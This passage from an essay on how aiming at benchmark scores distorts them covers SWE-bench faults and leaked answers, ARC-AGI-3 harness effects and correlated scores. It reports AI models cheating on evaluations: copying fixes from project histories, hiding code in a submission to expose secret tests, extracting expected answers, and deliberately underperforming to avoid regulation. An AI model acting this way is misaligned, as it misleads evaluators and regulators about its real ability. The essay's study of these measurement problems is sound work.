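Aiming at a score can make weather forecasts less useful even when nobody could have seen the answers. WeatherBench compares forecasting models on past weather and adds a new year of data annually, so a model that had only memorised old weather would soon score badly. But many of its scores average the errors in a forecast, which can reward hedging. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely, and none on the other. A forecaster who picks one town is right half the time, with an average squared error of 800. One who predicts 20 mm in both towns is never right but has an average squared error of only 400. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that machine learning models with high scores often hedge like this at longer range, producing blurry forecasts. They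 also say that the usual scores don't penalise errors about storms enough. The scores still measure average error correctly, but they are a poor guide for someone deciding whether to issue a storm warning.

Developers can also have a reason to want a low score. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 critical studies, some of which describe benchmarks as performative. They note that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and cite research showing that developers can make a model underperform on purpose. A score may be too low if a high one would bring extra regulation, while a score used in advertising is more likely to be too high.

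### Leaked answers and faulty questions

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Each problem comes from an open-source project where programmers have already fixed the bug. The model gets the bug report and the old code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI paid engineers to review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 good ones, which it called SWE-bench Verified.

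Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many of the 500 problems were faulty after all. Engineers had examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the bug report didn't mention that name, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

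That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a model can gain more from having seen the answers than from being better at programming.

Models had seen some of the problems before. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the bug report for some problems. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of these, it recalled which software version had introduced an option that the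 hidden tests required.

This leak may not be an effect of using the benchmark. SWE-bench's fixes were on public websites before anyone made a benchmark from them, and a company that trains on public code would have collected them anyway. GSM8K's problems, however, were written for the benchmark, so any copies in the training data are there because of it. A researcher could check whether models have memorized SWE-bench's fixes better than other fixes of the same age from the same projects. If they have, the benchmark's popularity probably helped spread the answers.

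OpenAI recommended switching to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. OpenAI's figure may be higher partly because it also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

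The lenient tests matter because they raise scores, while the strict ones lower them. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. Even if only 200 tasks are broken, just 531 are sound, so a model with this score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. It could have written an incomplete fix that the tests accepted, guessed what the tests required, or found the answer.

Some models did find the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes. The best measure of the effect is second-hand, from a blog post by the software company Hyrax (2026). It says that researchers at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in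 63% of the tasks it passed. When they blocked access to the records and restricted its internet access, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these figures are right, the model had looked up the fix for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points without that help. That would mean it could have solved most of those tasks itself, and that its score, though inflated, mostly reflected real skill, as with GSM8K.

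Heavy use can also make a benchmark more accurate, because people find its faults and repair them. SWE-bench Verified started out as such a repair. These repairs change the benchmark and not the AI systems, much as people revised Moore's law to fit the chips, so they aren't Barnesian performativity.

### One model, several scores

METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks it hid code in a trial submission to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

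| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

All three ways of scoring a cheating attempt have drawbacks. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and leaving it out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting scores robust.

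Choosing between these numbers is a measurement question, but the cheating itself may result from aiming at scores. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks can reward an answer that passes only by exploiting a bug in the checker. A model that learns to exploit such bugs could become harder to measure on every automatically scored test, even one its developer has never heard of. METR didn't trace the cause of the cheating, and it thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

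METR still concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its best competitors, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but if evaluators turn to the trend whenever a measurement is doubtful, their judgements will tend to agree with it, much as repairs can keep a training run on its predicted curve. Publishing all three estimates, as METR did, at least lets readers see how much METR's conclusion relies on the trend.

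ARC-AGI-3 produced an even more confusing pair of scores without any cheating. It is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A piece of software called a harness shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The organisation behind the test, ARC Prize, used two harnesses for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. These are some of the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

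| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness a few weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two changes had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show a similar effect.

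Both of Astra's scores are correct. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The error comes from comparing a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the improvement was 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large improvement, so the test did track real progress, but two-fifths of the reported gain came from changing the harness.

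### Does training for every test create a general ability?

The assumption that ability is a single thing is the best candidate for Barnesian performativity in benchmarks. People often combine many benchmarks into one index of general capability, which works only if models that do well on one test also do well on the others. Developers may have helped make that true by training for all the popular tests at once.

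Suppose one company concentrates on mathematics and another on coding:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Company A, specialised | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Company B, specialised | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Company A, trained for both tests | 89% | 91% | 90% |
| Company B, trained for both tests | 71% | 69% | 70% |

While the companies specialise, the average doesn't show customers what each company is good at. Once both companies train for both tests, the one with more money and better engineers scores higher on both, and the average predicts every score to within a point. Someone who saw only the later scores might conclude that AI ability had always been a single general ability.

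Scores on different benchmarks largely rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor, roughly each model's underlying level of ability, accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that five components explained about 97% of the variation across a larger set of benchmarks, which suggests that a few dimensions are enough to describe ability, though one is not necessarily enough.

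These analyses each cover a single period, so they can't show whether the single index used to fit worse. Their results also have a simpler explanation. If children aged 5 to 15 take reading and arithmetic tests, the two scores will be strongly correlated because older children are better at both. The correlation would be much weaker among ten-year-olds alone. Similarly, a collection of AI models mixes small, old ones with large, new ones, and more training compute tends to improve most skills whether or not anyone aims at a benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts that the main component of benchmark scores largely reflects model size.

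An experiment on preparing models for tests offers some support for the conjecture. Models often rank differently on two tests of similar skills, such as GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that the rankings agreed much better when every model practised on each test before taking it. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in how familiar the models were with the type of question.

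This suggests that whether aiming at a benchmark makes its scores more or less accurate depends on how evenly developers prepare. If they all train thoroughly for a test, familiarity no longer affects the ranking, which then reflects more general differences between the models. The ranking partly measures who prepared when only some of them do, as it did for GSM8K. However, the researchers prepared every model in the same way, and competing companies have no reason to make sure their rivals are equally prepared. The result shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it explains why benchmark scores are correlated today.

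The conjecture is plausible but unproven, because no one has tested it properly. A proper test would take models from 2020 and 2026 that were trained with similar amounts of compute, to remove most of the effect of size. It would run them on benchmarks that companies report in their announcements and on equally hard ones that hardly anyone uses. If scores on the popular benchmarks have become more closely correlated and scores on the obscure ones haven't, training for the tests is the likely cause. If both groups have changed equally, or neither has, the conjecture is probably wrong.

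Even if the conjecture is right, it is a problem for benchmarks that claim to measure something specific. A good test of reasoning should agree more closely with other tests of reasoning than with tests of knowledge. If one factor explains nearly all the variation in scores, a "reasoning" score measures little that is specific to reasoning, and the same training that makes the general index more accurate also makes the names of the individual tests less accurate. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that this already affects safety benchmarks, some of which correlate strongly with general capability. A company could then improve its safety score by training a more capable model, without making it any safer.
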